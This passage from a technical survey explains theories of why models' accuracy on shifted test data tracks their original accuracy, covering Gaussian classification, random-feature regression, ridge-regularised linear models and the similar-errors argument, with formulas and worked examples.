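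The other gap is that the theorem compares different weights on the same features, while each network computes its own features. Every network therefore has its own ratio α/γ, and the theorem does not imply that these ratios agree. The estimates for BN_Adapt had a standard deviation of 0.075 across architectures. If that spread were real, shifted accuracy would vary by more than 2 points in either direction at an original accuracy of 93%. Kim and colleagues present their result as a clue to why adaptation restores the trend, not as a full explanation.

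*Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) also uses the Gaussian setting, to study a related pattern in the agreement between classifiers.

### Shifts aimed at the models

Theorem 1 requires the shift direction to be independent of the classifiers. A real test has only one Δ, and treating it as random means assuming that it has no special relation to the models' weights. If someone chooses Δ after seeing θ, the product θ̂ᵀΔ can be anything from −1 to 1 in any number of dimensions, and the deviation from the line can reach β/(γσ).

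Miller and colleagues picked one classifier from their simulation and set Δ to −0.03θ̂. This shift is 3% as long as the random one, but it moves the targeted classifier 0.47 probit units below the linear trend, about nine times the typical deviation under the random shift. A classifier with 90% original accuracy would fall to 66%, instead of the 81.5% expected from the trend. Other classifiers lose accuracy in proportion to how closely their weights align with the target's. In the simulation, the linear trend broke down, most visibly for the targeted classifier.

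Adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters slightly to make a particular model fail, are the practical counterpart. Miller and colleagues cite attacks that may change each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 8/255 of its range. Ordinary networks get between 0% and 10% of the altered images right, however accurate they are on clean ones. A network trained to resist such attacks gets about 65% right with a clean accuracy of 91%, so no single increasing line can describe both kinds of network.

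A shift can also line up with the models' weights without an attacker. Suppose that models become more accurate on the original data partly by relying more on one feature, and that the shift reverses this feature's relation to the label. Then θ̂ᵀΔ becomes more negative as z rises. If it equals −kz, the formula for the shifted accuracy becomes

z′ = (α − βk/σ)·z/γ

The points still lie on a line, but the line slopes downward when βk is greater than ασ. Pretraining can break the independence in the other direction, since pretraining data that contain information about Δ may move a model above the line.

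Critics of the standard benchmarks focus on this assumption. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and finds that the linear trend disappears when they hold. Theorem 1 excludes this harmful case by assuming a random Δ, which in high dimensions almost never meets such conditions because it barely changes any feature that the models use.

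Salaudeen and colleagues found subsets of test images on which better models do worse. These subsets come close to a shift chosen with knowledge of the models. The reversal carried over to models not used in the search, so in terms of the Gaussian model, the weights of separately trained models must share some directions, and a shift that harms one can harm them all. Such a reversal can arise even when the shift is not chosen to harm the models. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves for a linear classification model that noisy training data and nuisance features can make shifted error large.

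## Random-feature regression in high dimensions

In the Gaussian classification model, the linear relationship fails when a shift changes the shape of the covariance, because equally accurate classifiers can depend on different features. In regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class, the relationship can stay exactly linear under any change of covariance, provided that the models differ only in size. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) proves this for a simple kind of two-layer network. The paper measures performance by squared error, so lower is better. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same.

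### Least squares with more or less data

Even ordinary least squares produces a linear relation between error on the original test set and error on the shifted one. Suppose each label is a weighted sum of n₀ input features plus noise of variance σ², and least squares estimates the weights from m training examples. The inputs are Gaussian, with covariance Σ in training and Σ* after the shift.

To compare the two covariances, take the eigenvectors of Σ, which are the directions along which the training inputs vary independently. Let λᵢ be the variance of the training inputs along direction i, and rᵢ the variance of the shifted inputs along the same direction. Proposition 3.1 of Tripuraneni and colleagues states that, for m > n₀ + 1,

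shifted error = σ² · n₀/(m − n₀ − 1) · (average of rᵢ/λᵢ)

This is the expected squared error, leaving out the noise in the test labels themselves.

The formula comes from the errors in the estimated weights. Averaged over Gaussian training sets, the error in the weight along direction i has variance σ²/(λᵢ(m − n₀ − 1)). This variance is large where λᵢ is small, because a weight is hard to estimate when the inputs hardly vary along its direction. A shifted input multiplies the variance by rᵢ, and summing over the n₀ directions gives the formula.

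Without a shift, rᵢ = λᵢ and the average of rᵢ/λᵢ is 1. The ratio of shifted to original error is therefore this average for any number of training examples, so the pair of errors moves along a straight line through the origin as m varies. The easy-and-hard model of Recht and colleagues gave a line of the same form, but it assumed a constant ratio, which here follows from least squares.

For example, take 300 independent features, of which 100 have variance 2 and 200 have variance 1/2, so that the average variance is 1. After an "even" shift, every feature has variance 1. The average of rᵢ/λᵢ is then

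(1/3)(1/2) + (2/3)(2) = 1.5

With σ² = 0.01, a model trained on 601 examples has an original error of 0.010 and a shifted error of 0.015. With 3,301 examples, the errors are 0.0010 and 0.0015. A "concentrated" shift, which raises the large variances to 8/3 and lowers the small ones to 1/6, reduces every model's error to 2/3 of its original value.

The ratio is constant only for models that use the same features. Suppose all 300 true weights have the same size and together give the labels a variance of 1 before noise. With unlimited data, a model that uses only the 100 high-variance features still misses the contribution of the other 200. Its errors are 0.33 before the even shift and 0.67 after it, a ratio of 2 instead of 1.5.

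### The random-feature model

In a random-feature model, unlike in least squares, the number of trainable weights can be chosen independently of the number of input features. The model is a two-layer network with n₁ hidden units. Each unit computes a random weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training fits only the output weights and leaves the first-layer weights at their random values.

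The fitting method is ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty, γ times the sum of the squared output weights. Tripuraneni and colleagues derive their line in the ridgeless limit, where γ shrinks to zero. In this limit, an overparameterised network (here, n₁ > m) fits every training label exactly, using the smallest output weights that can do so.

The error of a finite network depends on its random weights and training sample. Tripuraneni and colleagues remove this dependence with the proportional limit, in which the number of input features n₀, the number of examples m and the width n₁ all go to infinity while two ratios stay fixed:

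φ = n₀/m

ψ = n₀/n₁

A wider network has a smaller ψ, and a network is overparameterised when ψ < φ. In the high-dimensional limit, the random fluctuations average out and the error converges to a fixed number. Simulations with only 512 input features agree well with the limiting formulas.

In this limit, the hidden units behave like linear functions of the input plus independent noise, so the network learns only linear rules, and any nonlinear part of the true rule acts like extra label noise. The analysis therefore uses a linear true rule with random weights that favour no direction.

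The error depends on the shift through the joint spectrum of the two covariances, which is the distribution of the pairs (λᵢ, rᵢ). Separate lists of the variances before and after the shift would not be enough to determine the error, because it also depends on whether the shifted inputs vary most in directions that the training inputs covered well or barely covered.

### Why changing the width gives an exact line

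Suppose first that the shift leaves the average input variance unchanged. The error formula in Corollary 5.1 of Tripuraneni and colleagues is easiest to read in terms of an "unlearned share" for each direction:

uᵢ = φ/(φ + κλᵢ)

This is the fraction of the true weight along direction i that is missing from the network's prediction, averaged over training samples and random first layers. It is small where the training inputs vary a lot. For an overparameterised network without a penalty, the number κ is the positive solution of

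κ = 1/(ω + A), where A = average of λᵢuᵢ

The constant ω measures the noise that the nonlinear function adds. For ReLU with an average input variance of 1, ω is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36.

Let A* be the average of rᵢuᵢ, the counterpart of A for the shifted inputs. The corollary then becomes

shifted error = P* + (σ² + A) · (ω + A*)/(ω + A) · ψ/(φ − ψ)

where

P* = average of rᵢuᵢ² + c · average of rᵢuᵢ(1 − uᵢ)

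c = (σ² + B)/(ω + B), with B = average of λᵢuᵢ²

Replacing every rᵢ with λᵢ turns A* into A and P* into a corresponding constant P, which gives the original error:

original error = P + (σ² + A) · ψ/(φ − ψ)

The equation for κ does not contain ψ, so uᵢ, A, A*, P and P* do not depend on the width. Width enters both errors only through ψ/(φ − ψ), which equals m/(n₁ − m), the number of examples divided by the number of hidden units in excess of m. Solving the second equation for this factor and substituting it into the first gives

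shifted error = a × original error + (P* − aP)

a = (ω + A*)/(ω + A)

The slope a and the intercept are the same for every width, so the line is exact. The slope depends on how much the shifted inputs vary along poorly learned directions relative to the original inputs, with the noise from the nonlinear function added to both amounts.

The width-dependent term is the variance from the random first layer when the training data are held fixed. This variance shrinks as the network becomes wider, and the error falls towards P or P*. In an infinitely wide network the variance is zero, but the error from limited and noisy training data remains. The models on the line all learn the same function on average and differ only in the size of the random-layer variance.

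The table applies the formulas to the two shifts from the least-squares example, using a ReLU network with φ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.01. A model that always predicts zero would have an error of 1 in each column.

| Hidden units per example | Original error | Error after even shift | Error after concentrated shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.365 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.183 | 0.243 | 0.144 |
| 5 | 0.130 | 0.182 | 0.095 |
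| 11 | 0.098 | 0.146 | 0.066 |
| Infinitely many | 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.047 |

The slope is 1.14 for the even shift and 0.91 for the concentrated one. Unlike the least-squares line, neither passes through the origin.

Whether a wider network counts as more robust depends on the measure, as it did for the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Recht and colleagues. Tripuraneni and colleagues conclude that overparameterisation makes models more robust, because the gap between shifted and original error shrinks as width grows. For the even shift, the gap falls from 0.075 to 0.045, but the ratio of shifted to original error rises from 1.26 to 1.58.

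If the shift also changes the average input variance, the line stays exact and the slope becomes

a = (ρ*/ρ) · (ω* + A*)/(ω + A)

ρ measures the strength of the linear part of the nonlinear function and can depend on the scale of the inputs. Stars mark values after the shift. For ReLU, ρ doesn't depend on the scale, and doubling all the input variances doubles every network's error, which gives a line of slope 2 through the origin.

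### Easier and harder shifts

Tripuraneni and colleagues also define when one shift is easier than another without reference to any model. Suppose two shifts start from the same training distribution and produce variances rᵢ and sᵢ along direction i. The first is easier if the ratio rᵢ/sᵢ never falls as λᵢ increases and the average of rᵢ is no larger than the average of sᵢ. An easier shift puts relatively more of its variance in directions that varied a lot in training.

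A shift is called hard or easy if it is harder or easier than no shift. When the average variance is unchanged, a shift is hard if rᵢ/λᵢ never increases as λᵢ increases, and easy if it never decreases. In the example, the even shift is hard because rᵢ/λᵢ is 2 for the low-variance features and 1/2 for the high-variance ones. The concentrated shift is easy because the values are 1/3 and 4/3, respectively.

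This ordering determines whether the slope is above or below 1. The unlearned share uᵢ falls as λᵢ rises, so a hard shift moves variance from well-learned directions to poorly learned ones. That makes A* at least as large as A, and the slope at least 1. An easy shift moves variance the other way, so the slope is at most 1. The formula for the slope doesn't include the label noise, so these bounds hold at any noise level.

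Harder shifts are guaranteed to give larger errors only if the label noise σ² is at most ω. With noisier labels, a network can have a larger error after an easy shift than after a hard one, though in the calculations of Tripuraneni and colleagues this reversal disappeared when they tuned the ridge penalty optimally.

Many pairs of shifts also can't be ordered by difficulty. In one example, the training variances are 0.6, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04, and each shift only reassigns these values to different directions. Reversing their order gives a hard shift. For two of the other reassignments, the ratio of variances rises in some places and falls in others, and which one produces the larger error depends on the network's width and nonlinear function. Each of these shifts still has its own exact line when the network is overparameterised and has no ridge penalty.

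Tripuraneni and colleagues cite results on two shifted ImageNet test sets as support. The slope is above 1 on greyscale images, which are harder for the classifiers, and below 1 on the easier TopImages set. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it, because they base the labels "hard" and "easy" on the greyscale corruption and the crowd workers' agreement rather than measured covariances. The difficulty model also predicts this pattern for accurate classifiers on plain axes.

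### Where the line bends

The derivation fails for underparameterised networks, those with fewer hidden units than training examples. The equation for κ then becomes

κ = (n₁/m)/(ω + A)

so width changes how much the network learns in every direction, as well as the amount of random-layer noise. Tripuraneni and colleagues found strongly curved trends in this regime.

In the running example with the even shift, a network with half as many hidden units as examples has an original error of 0.77 and a shifted error of 0.96. An overparameterised network with the same original error has a shifted error of 0.91. As the width shrinks towards zero, the network learns nothing and both errors approach 1, whereas the line would give a shifted error of 1.17 at an original error of 1. Tripuraneni and colleagues compare this with the bend that weak classifiers produce in real accuracy plots, where they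 also approach chance level on both test sets.

A ridge penalty makes the line approximate. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, bounded the deviation for overparameterised networks. With a and b the slope and intercept of the ridgeless line, their Corollary 4.4 states that

|shifted error − a × original error − b| ≤ C · (γ + √(ψγ) + ψγ + γ√(ψγ) + ψγ²)/(1 − ψ/φ + √(ψγ))²

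The constant C depends on φ, the joint spectrum, the label noise and the nonlinear function, but not on the width or the penalty.

For a fixed width and a small penalty, √(ψγ) is the largest term in the numerator, so a penalty 100 times smaller makes the bound about ten times smaller. In an infinitely wide network, ψ is zero and the bound is Cγ, which is still positive because the penalty also changes what such a network learns. If the number of hidden units is close to the number of examples, the denominator is close to zero and the bound is too large to be useful.

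Since C has no stated value, the bound gives the rate at which the deviation shrinks but not its size. Calculations suggest the deviation is small. In the running example, a penalty of γ = 0.005 raises the errors of the infinitely wide network from 0.077 and 0.121 to 0.081 and 0.128, a point less than 0.002 above the ridgeless line. Tripuraneni and colleagues also found deviations too small to see on an ordinary plot. These results are for a fixed penalty and varying width, and don't cover models that differ in their penalties.

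The theorem also assumes that the labelling rule stays the same. Lee and colleagues cite this assumption to explain why random-feature networks trained on real images, including the cancer-tissue images of Camelyon17, showed no clear linear trend in squared error.

But the explanation is incomplete, because a new linear rule would still produce a line in this model. The variance of a network's predictions doesn't depend on the test labels, and the average prediction of an overparameterised ridgeless network doesn't depend on its width. Changing the rule would therefore add the same amount to every network's shifted error, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The missing trend on real images probably has another cause, such as inputs that are far from Gaussian.

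### How much of the observed trend this explains

The theorem is exact, but it covers only squared error on untransformed axes. The observed trend is in classification accuracy and is closest to linear on probit or logit axes. A linear relation in squared error does not by itself imply one in accuracy, whether the axes are untransformed, probit or logit.

The restriction to models that differ only in width is more serious. The CIFAR-10 models of Miller and colleagues stayed on one line when the amount of training data changed. In the random-feature model, changing the amount of data changes φ, which changes both the slope and the intercept. Doubling the training set in the running example lowers the slope for the even shift from 1.14 to 1.10. Before the doubling, an infinitely wide network has an original error of 0.077 and a shifted error of 0.121. With twice the data, a network with 2.9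 hidden units per example has the same original error but a shifted error of only 0.095, so the two networks are on different lines.

The theorem also can't explain why some covariate shifts show no trend. Independent pixel noise, which destroyed the trend on CIFAR-10, is a hard shift in the sense of Tripuraneni and colleagues, and the theorem predicts an exact line for it, as it does for any change of covariance. This doesn't contradict the data, because the CIFAR-10 models differed in much more than width. So a line for networks of one kind is weak evidence that other kinds of model will fall on it too.

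The theorem does add another way for a linear trend to arise, in which the models in a group have all learned the same rule and differ only in one source of noise.

Later theory has extended the error formulas more than the linear relation itself. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) shows that random features remain equivalent to a simpler Gaussian model when the amount of data, the dimension and the width don't grow in proportion. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) derives general error formulas that include those for linear random-feature models as special cases. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) gives exact formulas for random features under covariate shift, including for networks partway through training. One could use these formulas to check whether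 a network moves during training along the line traced by varying the width, just as real networks move along their own lines.

Kernel methods correspond to infinitely wide random-feature networks, so for a given training set and penalty they contribute a single point to the line. *High-Dimensional Kernel Methods under Covariate Shift* (2024) analyses them when the training examples are reweighted to correct for the shift. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) gives conditions under which the error of overparameterised ridge regression shrinks at the same rate with and without a shift. That result bounds the shifted error but does not imply that it is a linear function of the original error.

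Some work also allows the labelling rule to change. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, study the best ridge penalty under both kinds of shift and find that it can be negative. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, cites evidence that changes in the labelling rule may be more common than covariate shift in tabular data, because of missing variables and hidden confounders. Its literature survey found only two articles on how random-feature ridge regression performs out of distribution. Tripuraneni and colleagues left open what happens when the network's first layer is also trained, and when the loss is designed for classification, such as the logistic loss.

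## Linear models with ridge regularisation

For random-feature networks, the exact line holds only when the networks differ in width alone. Real models also stay on their line when developers change the amount of training data or the strength of regularisation. In *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2024) study linear models that differ in the amount of training data, regularisation strength, training loss and amount of label noise. They ask when a single increasing curve links original and shifted risk for all such models. The conditions are looser for classification error than for squared error.

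### Signal and noise in the trained weights

A linear model gives an input x the score xᵀβ, where β is its vector of weights. In regression the score is the prediction, and in classification its sign is. A true weight vector β* determines the correct answers in the same way, and the training labels may add noise to them. Training picks the β that minimises

Σ ℓ(yᵢ, xᵢᵀβ) + (λ/2)‖β‖²

The first term sums a convex loss ℓ, such as the squared or logistic loss, over the n training examples. The second term, the ridge penalty, pulls all the weights towards zero, more strongly for larger λ.

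The training inputs are Gaussian with mean zero. They vary equally in every direction of some subspace and not at all outside it. As n and the number of features grow in a fixed ratio, the trained weights come to behave like

β̂ = aβ* + cg

within that subspace, and are zero outside it. Here g is a vector of independent standard normal noise, a says how much of the true rule the model has learned, and c says how much noise it has picked up. This result rests on a theorem by Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, whose Gaussian model also reproduced learning curves measured on a range of realistic datasets.

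Changing the sample size, penalty, loss or label noise changes a and c but not the form of β̂, so these two numbers describe each trained model. All models lie on one curve only if the original and shifted risks depend on the same single combination of a and c.

### Three numbers for the shift

Three numbers also describe the shift. (Two of their symbols, γ and κ, had other meanings in the random-feature formulas.)

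- κ is the average variance of the shifted inputs over the training directions, where each direction had variance 1 before the shift.
- γ is the same average, but weighted by the squared true weights, so directions that matter more for the answer count for more.
- μ is the variance of the true score xᵀβ* after the shift, divided by the part of it that comes from the training directions. It is 1 if nothing relevant lies outside them.

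Suppose that half the features have true weights of size 3 and half of size 1, and that the shift halves the variance of the first group and doubles that of the second. Then κ is (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25, and γ is (0.5 × 9 + 2 × 1)/10 = 0.65. γ is smaller than κ because the shift moves variance away from the features with larger weights. If the shift instead doubled the variance of the first group and halved that of the second, κ would still be 1.25 but γ would be 1.85.

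LeJeune and colleagues call a shift task-independent if γ = κ, which happens when the changes in variance are unrelated to the true weights. The shift makes classification harder when κ/γ is above 1 and easier when it is below 1.

### Squared error needs a task-independent shift

Let σ² be the variance of the true weights and r the share of all directions that the training subspace covers. Substituting β̂ into the squared difference between true and predicted scores gives

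R_P = r[σ²(1 − a)² + c²]

R_Q = r[γσ²(1 − a)² + κc² + γσ²(μ − 1)]

where R_P is the original risk and R_Q the shifted one. The shift multiplies the error from incomplete learning by γ and the error from noise by κ. If these factors are equal, a and c drop out:

R_Q = γR_P + γrσ²(μ − 1)

This line is part (a) of Theorem 3. The intercept is the error from relevant directions that the training inputs never covered, and no amount of training data removes it.

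If γ and κ differ, no single curve relates shifted risk to original risk. In the example with γ = 0.65 and κ = 1.25, a model with an original risk of 1 has a shifted risk of 0.65 if its error comes entirely from shrunken weights, and 1.25 if it comes entirely from noise.

The choice of penalty shows the same conflict. Patil and colleagues consider training inputs that vary equally in every direction, with more features than examples. The best penalty for the original distribution is then positive, but if the shift adds variance where the true weights are large, the best penalty for the shifted distribution can be negative, which enlarges the weights instead of shrinking them. In such a case γ exceeds κ, so shrinkage adds more error after the shift than noise does.

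The formulas for R_P and R_Q also assume that the shifted inputs vary independently inside and outside the training subspace. LeJeune and colleagues drop this assumption in a simpler theorem about models that are fitted to the full training distribution, rather than a sample from it, and differ only in their penalty λ. Each model learns the component of the true weights in the training subspace, multiplied by α = 1/(1 + λ). The relation between the two risks is linear if one of the two input subspaces contains the other, or if the true weights lie entirely in the training subspace. It is also linear on average if the true weights are random with no preferred direction.

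A two-feature example shows what can go wrong otherwise. The training inputs vary only in the first feature, the true weights are (1, −1), and in the shifted inputs the two features are always equal. The features then cancel, so the correct answer to every shifted input is zero, which is also what a model that has learned nothing predicts. As the model learns the first weight and α rises from 0 to 1, the original risk (1 − α)² falls from 1 to 0, while the shifted risk α²/2 rises from 0 to 0.5.

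### Classification error allows more

In classification, R_P and R_Q are the shares of inputs on which the model's score and the true score have opposite signs. Both scores are normal with mean zero. If their correlation is cos θ, their signs differ with probability θ/π, just as two lines through the centre of a circle, at an angle θ to each other, disagree about the share θ/π of the circle. Working out the correlation from β̂ gives

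tan(πR_P) = c/(aσ)

So classification error depends only on the ratio of noise to signal in the weights. Shrinking all the weights equally has no effect, because it doesn't change the sign of any score, and this removes the condition γ = κ. The shift multiplies the noise variance by κ and the signal variance by γ. If μ = 1, then

log tan(πR_Q) = log tan(πR_P) + ½ log(κ/γ)

For any μ, part (b) of Theorem 3 states that

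sec²(πR_Q) = (κμ/γ)(sec²(πR_P) − 1) + μ

where sec is 1 divided by the cosine. After the transform sec²(πR), this is a straight line.

Take κ/γ = 5 and μ = 1. For an original error of 10%, πR_P is an angle of 18 degrees, whose tangent is 0.325. Multiplying by √5 gives 0.727, the tangent of 36 degrees, so the shifted error is 20%. The table adds other errors, and a shift that only introduces unseen directions:

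| Original error | Shifted error, κ/γ = 5, μ = 1 | Shifted error, κ/γ = 1, μ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 10.8% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 20.0% | 13.9% |
| 20% | 32.4% | 22.0% |
| 30% | 40.0% | 31.1% |

A model that is perfect on the original distribution stays perfect on the shifted one when μ = 1, but gets almost 10% of the shifted inputs wrong when μ = 1.1. A small amount of unseen signal therefore greatly reduces the accuracy of accurate models but has very little effect on weak ones.

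LeJeune and colleagues suggest that rebuilt test sets may have no unseen directions, so that μ is 1 and only κ/γ changes. Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are compatible with this. Their most accurate network misclassified 4.5% of the new images, which implies under the two-class formula that μ is at most 1.02. This is only a rough check because CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

In simulations with 800 features and 1,000 examples, the models already lay close to the predicted curves. For regression, the prediction was R_Q = 1.56R_P + 0.20. For classification, the team trained ridge and logistic regression on labels that were wrong 20% of the time, and ridge regression on noiseless numerical labels. All three followed the same curve as the penalty varied. Individual models sometimes reversed direction over short stretches, which the theorem rules out only in the limit.

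### How close this is to a probit line

The equation for μ = 1 is a line of slope 1 on log tan axes. It has the same form as a uniform increase in difficulty, where log(aσ/c) is the model's skill and every example becomes harder by ½ log(κ/γ).

LeJeune and colleagues point out that log tan(πR), where R is the error, is close to √2 times the probit of twice the error, √2 · Φ⁻¹(2R). In their comparison, replacing one function with the other changes R by at most one percentage point. Guessing between two classes gives an error of 50%, so 2R is the error as a fraction of the error from guessing. Miller and colleagues used the probit of accuracy, with no correction for chance.

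The next table shows how far each model falls on three scales when κ/γ = 5 and μ = 1. A line of slope 1 would give the same number in every row.

| Original error | Fall in probit of accuracy | Fall in probit corrected for chance | Fall in logit of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

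On the log tan scale, every model falls by 0.80. For accurate models, the ordinary logit comes closest to this constant drop, because both scales turn a small error into roughly its logarithm. For errors between 10% and 30%, the corrected probit matches better. On plain probit axes, the predicted trend is curved, with a slope of about 0.5 for models close to guessing and about 1.1 between errors of 5% and 1%.

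The probit slopes that Baek and colleagues measured are close to 1 for the rebuilt ImageNet test set and the satellite images, but only 0.76 to 0.84 for four shifts of CIFAR-10. Failing to correct for chance explains little of the gap, since correcting the fitted CIFAR-10.1 line for ten-class guessing raises its slope only from 0.84 to about 0.86. A μ above 1 would lower the slope, but it would also bend the trend, and the CIFAR-10.1 trend is nearly straight, with an R² of 0.999. A change in κ/γ alone therefore doesn't account for the CIFAR-10 slopes, although they don't refute the theorem, because it covers only two classes.

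### Object detectors and handwritten digits

To see whether linear trends also occur in squared error, LeJeune and colleagues measured how accurately 13 object detectors, networks that draw boxes around the things in a photograph, placed the corners of boxes around people. The detectors were trained on the photo dataset COCO, and the shifted test set was VOC 2012. Every detector had a larger squared error on VOC than on COCO, and the two errors were approximately linearly related.

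They then examined the 512 features that one detector, YOLOv5, uses to compute its boxes. On each dataset, the 100 directions with the most variance accounted for about 96% of the total variance. The two sets of directions had a similarity of 0.855, where 1 means that they span the same subspace. Two random subspaces of this size would score about 0.44.

This is suggestive, but it does not meet the theorem's condition that one subspace contain the other. At a similarity of 0.855, about 27% of the squared length of a typical direction in one subspace lies outside the other. The detectors also compute different features, whereas the theorem compares models that use the same ones. LeJeune and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their results to apply mainly within a family of similar models.

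*COCO-O* (2023) tested a larger collection of more than 100 detectors under six kinds of natural shift. The detectors show a trend in mean average precision, the standard measure of how well a detector finds and labels objects. The paper's baseline for effective robustness is a line fitted to the older detectors.

The classification task was to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. LeJeune and colleagues trained seven network architectures on MNIST, a standard set of digits, and tested them on ARDIS, a harder set from Swedish church records. They recorded each network's accuracy when it first reached 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% during training, and again at the end. They repeated this eight times, then chose the μ and κ/γ that gave the best-fitting curve for each architecture.

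The curves fitted well for every architecture except ResNet50, whose ARDIS accuracy dipped when its MNIST accuracy was around 90%. Other networks showed smaller dips at the same stage. LeJeune and colleagues say the likely cause is that the features change during training, while the theorem assumes they stay fixed. The test is also lenient, since a curve with two adjustable parameters can fairly easily fit six points that rise smoothly.

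Different architectures followed different curves. This is consistent with the theory, because each architecture has its own features and so its own κ, γ and μ. But the theory doesn't explain why such different kinds of model fall on the same line on CIFAR-10. Like the Gaussian classification theorem, Theorem 3 doesn't imply that the shift has nearly the same parameters in every model's feature space.

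### Where the relation breaks down

The simple form of Theorem 3 assumes that the training inputs vary equally in all the directions they cover. If they don't, the ridge penalty shrinks the weights of low-variance directions more than the others, and describing a model requires a third number. LeJeune and colleagues also prove a general version for this case, which for squared error gives a single line only if the shift multiplies the variance by the same average factor at every level of training variance. Real features rarely have equal variance, and those of YOLOv5 don't. Unequal variance is also why changing the amount of data moved random-feature networks onto a different line.

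Logistic loss and hinge loss (another common training loss for classifiers) cause no trouble in training, but they break the relation when they replace classification error as the measure of performance. Classification error depends only on the sign of a score, while these losses also depend on its size. Suppose that a classifier gives every input a score of size s and gets a share e of them wrong. Its logistic loss is

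log(1 + exp(−s)) + es

If e is 5% before the shift and 20% after it, raising s from 1 to 3 lowers the original loss from 0.36 to 0.20 but raises the shifted loss from 0.51 to 0.65. Greater confidence reduces the loss when errors are rare and increases it when they are common. LeJeune and colleagues found such reversals in simulations with μ = 1.2, and advise developers to choose between classifiers by error instead of loss.

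Losses can still be closely related in practice, as they are in language models. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) relates losses on different text datasets with two fitted numbers, and *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that shifted power laws describe such relations well across architectures and training settings. The counterexample shows only that no such relation is guaranteed, so these results don't contradict it. The relation may hold in language models because their confidence and accuracy improve together.

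Unlike the ridge penalty, an ℓ1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, sets small weights to exactly zero. The share of a true weight that the model learns then depends on that weight's size, so no single number a gives the share for every weight. The relation still holds if the shift is task-independent, because the differences average out, but otherwise it generally fails.

In the earlier example with true weights of size 3 and 1, suppose that an ℓ1 model has no noise but has dropped all the weights of size 1, which gives it an original error of 10.2%. A ridge model can have the same original error because of noise. When the shift halves the variance of the large-weight features and doubles that of the others, the ridge model's error rises to 13.8% and the ℓ1 model's to 18.7%. The ℓ1 model's error rises more because the model has dropped the features that the shift makes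 more important.

The last counterexample comes from denoising, where a model receives a signal with added noise and tries to recover the signal. The best linear method with a ridge penalty keeps only the part of its input that lies in the training subspace and multiplies it by α = 1/(1 + v + λ), where v is the noise variance. Let h measure the overlap between the original and shifted signal subspaces, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). If the subspaces have the same dimension and the noise is equally strong before and after the shift, Theorem 4 becomes

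R_Q = hR_P + (1 − h) + (1 − h)α²v

When v is small, the last term is negligible and the relation is nearly linear. When the noise is as strong as the signal (v = 1) and h = 0.5, lowering the penalty from a very large value to zero reduces the original risk steadily from 1 to 0.5. The shifted risk falls from 1 to 0.83 and then rises to 0.88. After the shift, half of the signal lies where the model can't recover it, but the output contains as much noise as before, so the shifted risk is lowest when the output is shrunk more.

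With enough measurements, the same formula holds approximately for compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from fewer random measurements than the signal has coordinates. The line is again nearly straight when noise is low.

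## The argument from similar errors

The explanations so far assume that the data has a definite form, such as normally distributed difficulty or Gaussian inputs. Mania and Sra derive an approximately straight trend on plain axes without assuming any such form. They assume instead that better models get right nearly everything that worse models get right, and that the shift does not greatly change the proportion of examples on which models differ.

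### Ordered models and close distributions

A set of models is ordered if, for any two of them, the more accurate one gets right every example that the less accurate one gets right. This amounts to a shared, noise-free difficulty scale on which each example has a threshold, and a model gets the example right if it is good enough to pass that threshold.

Real models break the order on some examples. The dominance probability of a pair is the chance, on the original distribution D, that the less accurate model is right and the more accurate one is wrong. It is zero for every pair in an ordered set, and Mania and Sra assume that it never exceeds a small number ζ. The assumption grew out of *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), which used the similarity of models' predictions to explain why years of reusing the same test sets had done so little harm.

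The other condition compares D with the shifted distribution D′. Any three models sort the examples into eight groups, according to which of the three are right. Let p be a group's probability under D and q its probability under D′. The distributions are (δ₁, δ₂, ν₁, ν₂)-close if, for every three models and six of the eight groups,

(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂

The δs limit the relative change in a group's size, and the νs allow a small absolute change, which matters mostly for rare groups. The condition leaves out the examples that all three models get right and the ones they all get wrong. A change in the size of either group moves all three shifted accuracies together, so it can't push one point off the line through the other two.

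This condition is much weaker than a small total variation distance, because it covers only these groups instead of every possible event. D and D′ can satisfy it even when the total variation distance between them is large.

### The proof for three ordered models

Take three ordered models with original accuracies x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃. Because of the order, an example that any of them gets right belongs to one of three groups: those all three get right (p₁₂₃), those only the middle and best models get right (p₂₃), and those only the best gets right (p₃). The accuracies are

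x₁ = p₁₂₃

x₂ = p₁₂₃ + p₂₃

x₃ = p₁₂₃ + p₂₃ + p₃

so the gaps between them are the sizes of two groups: x₂ − x₁ = p₂₃ and x₃ − x₂ = p₃.

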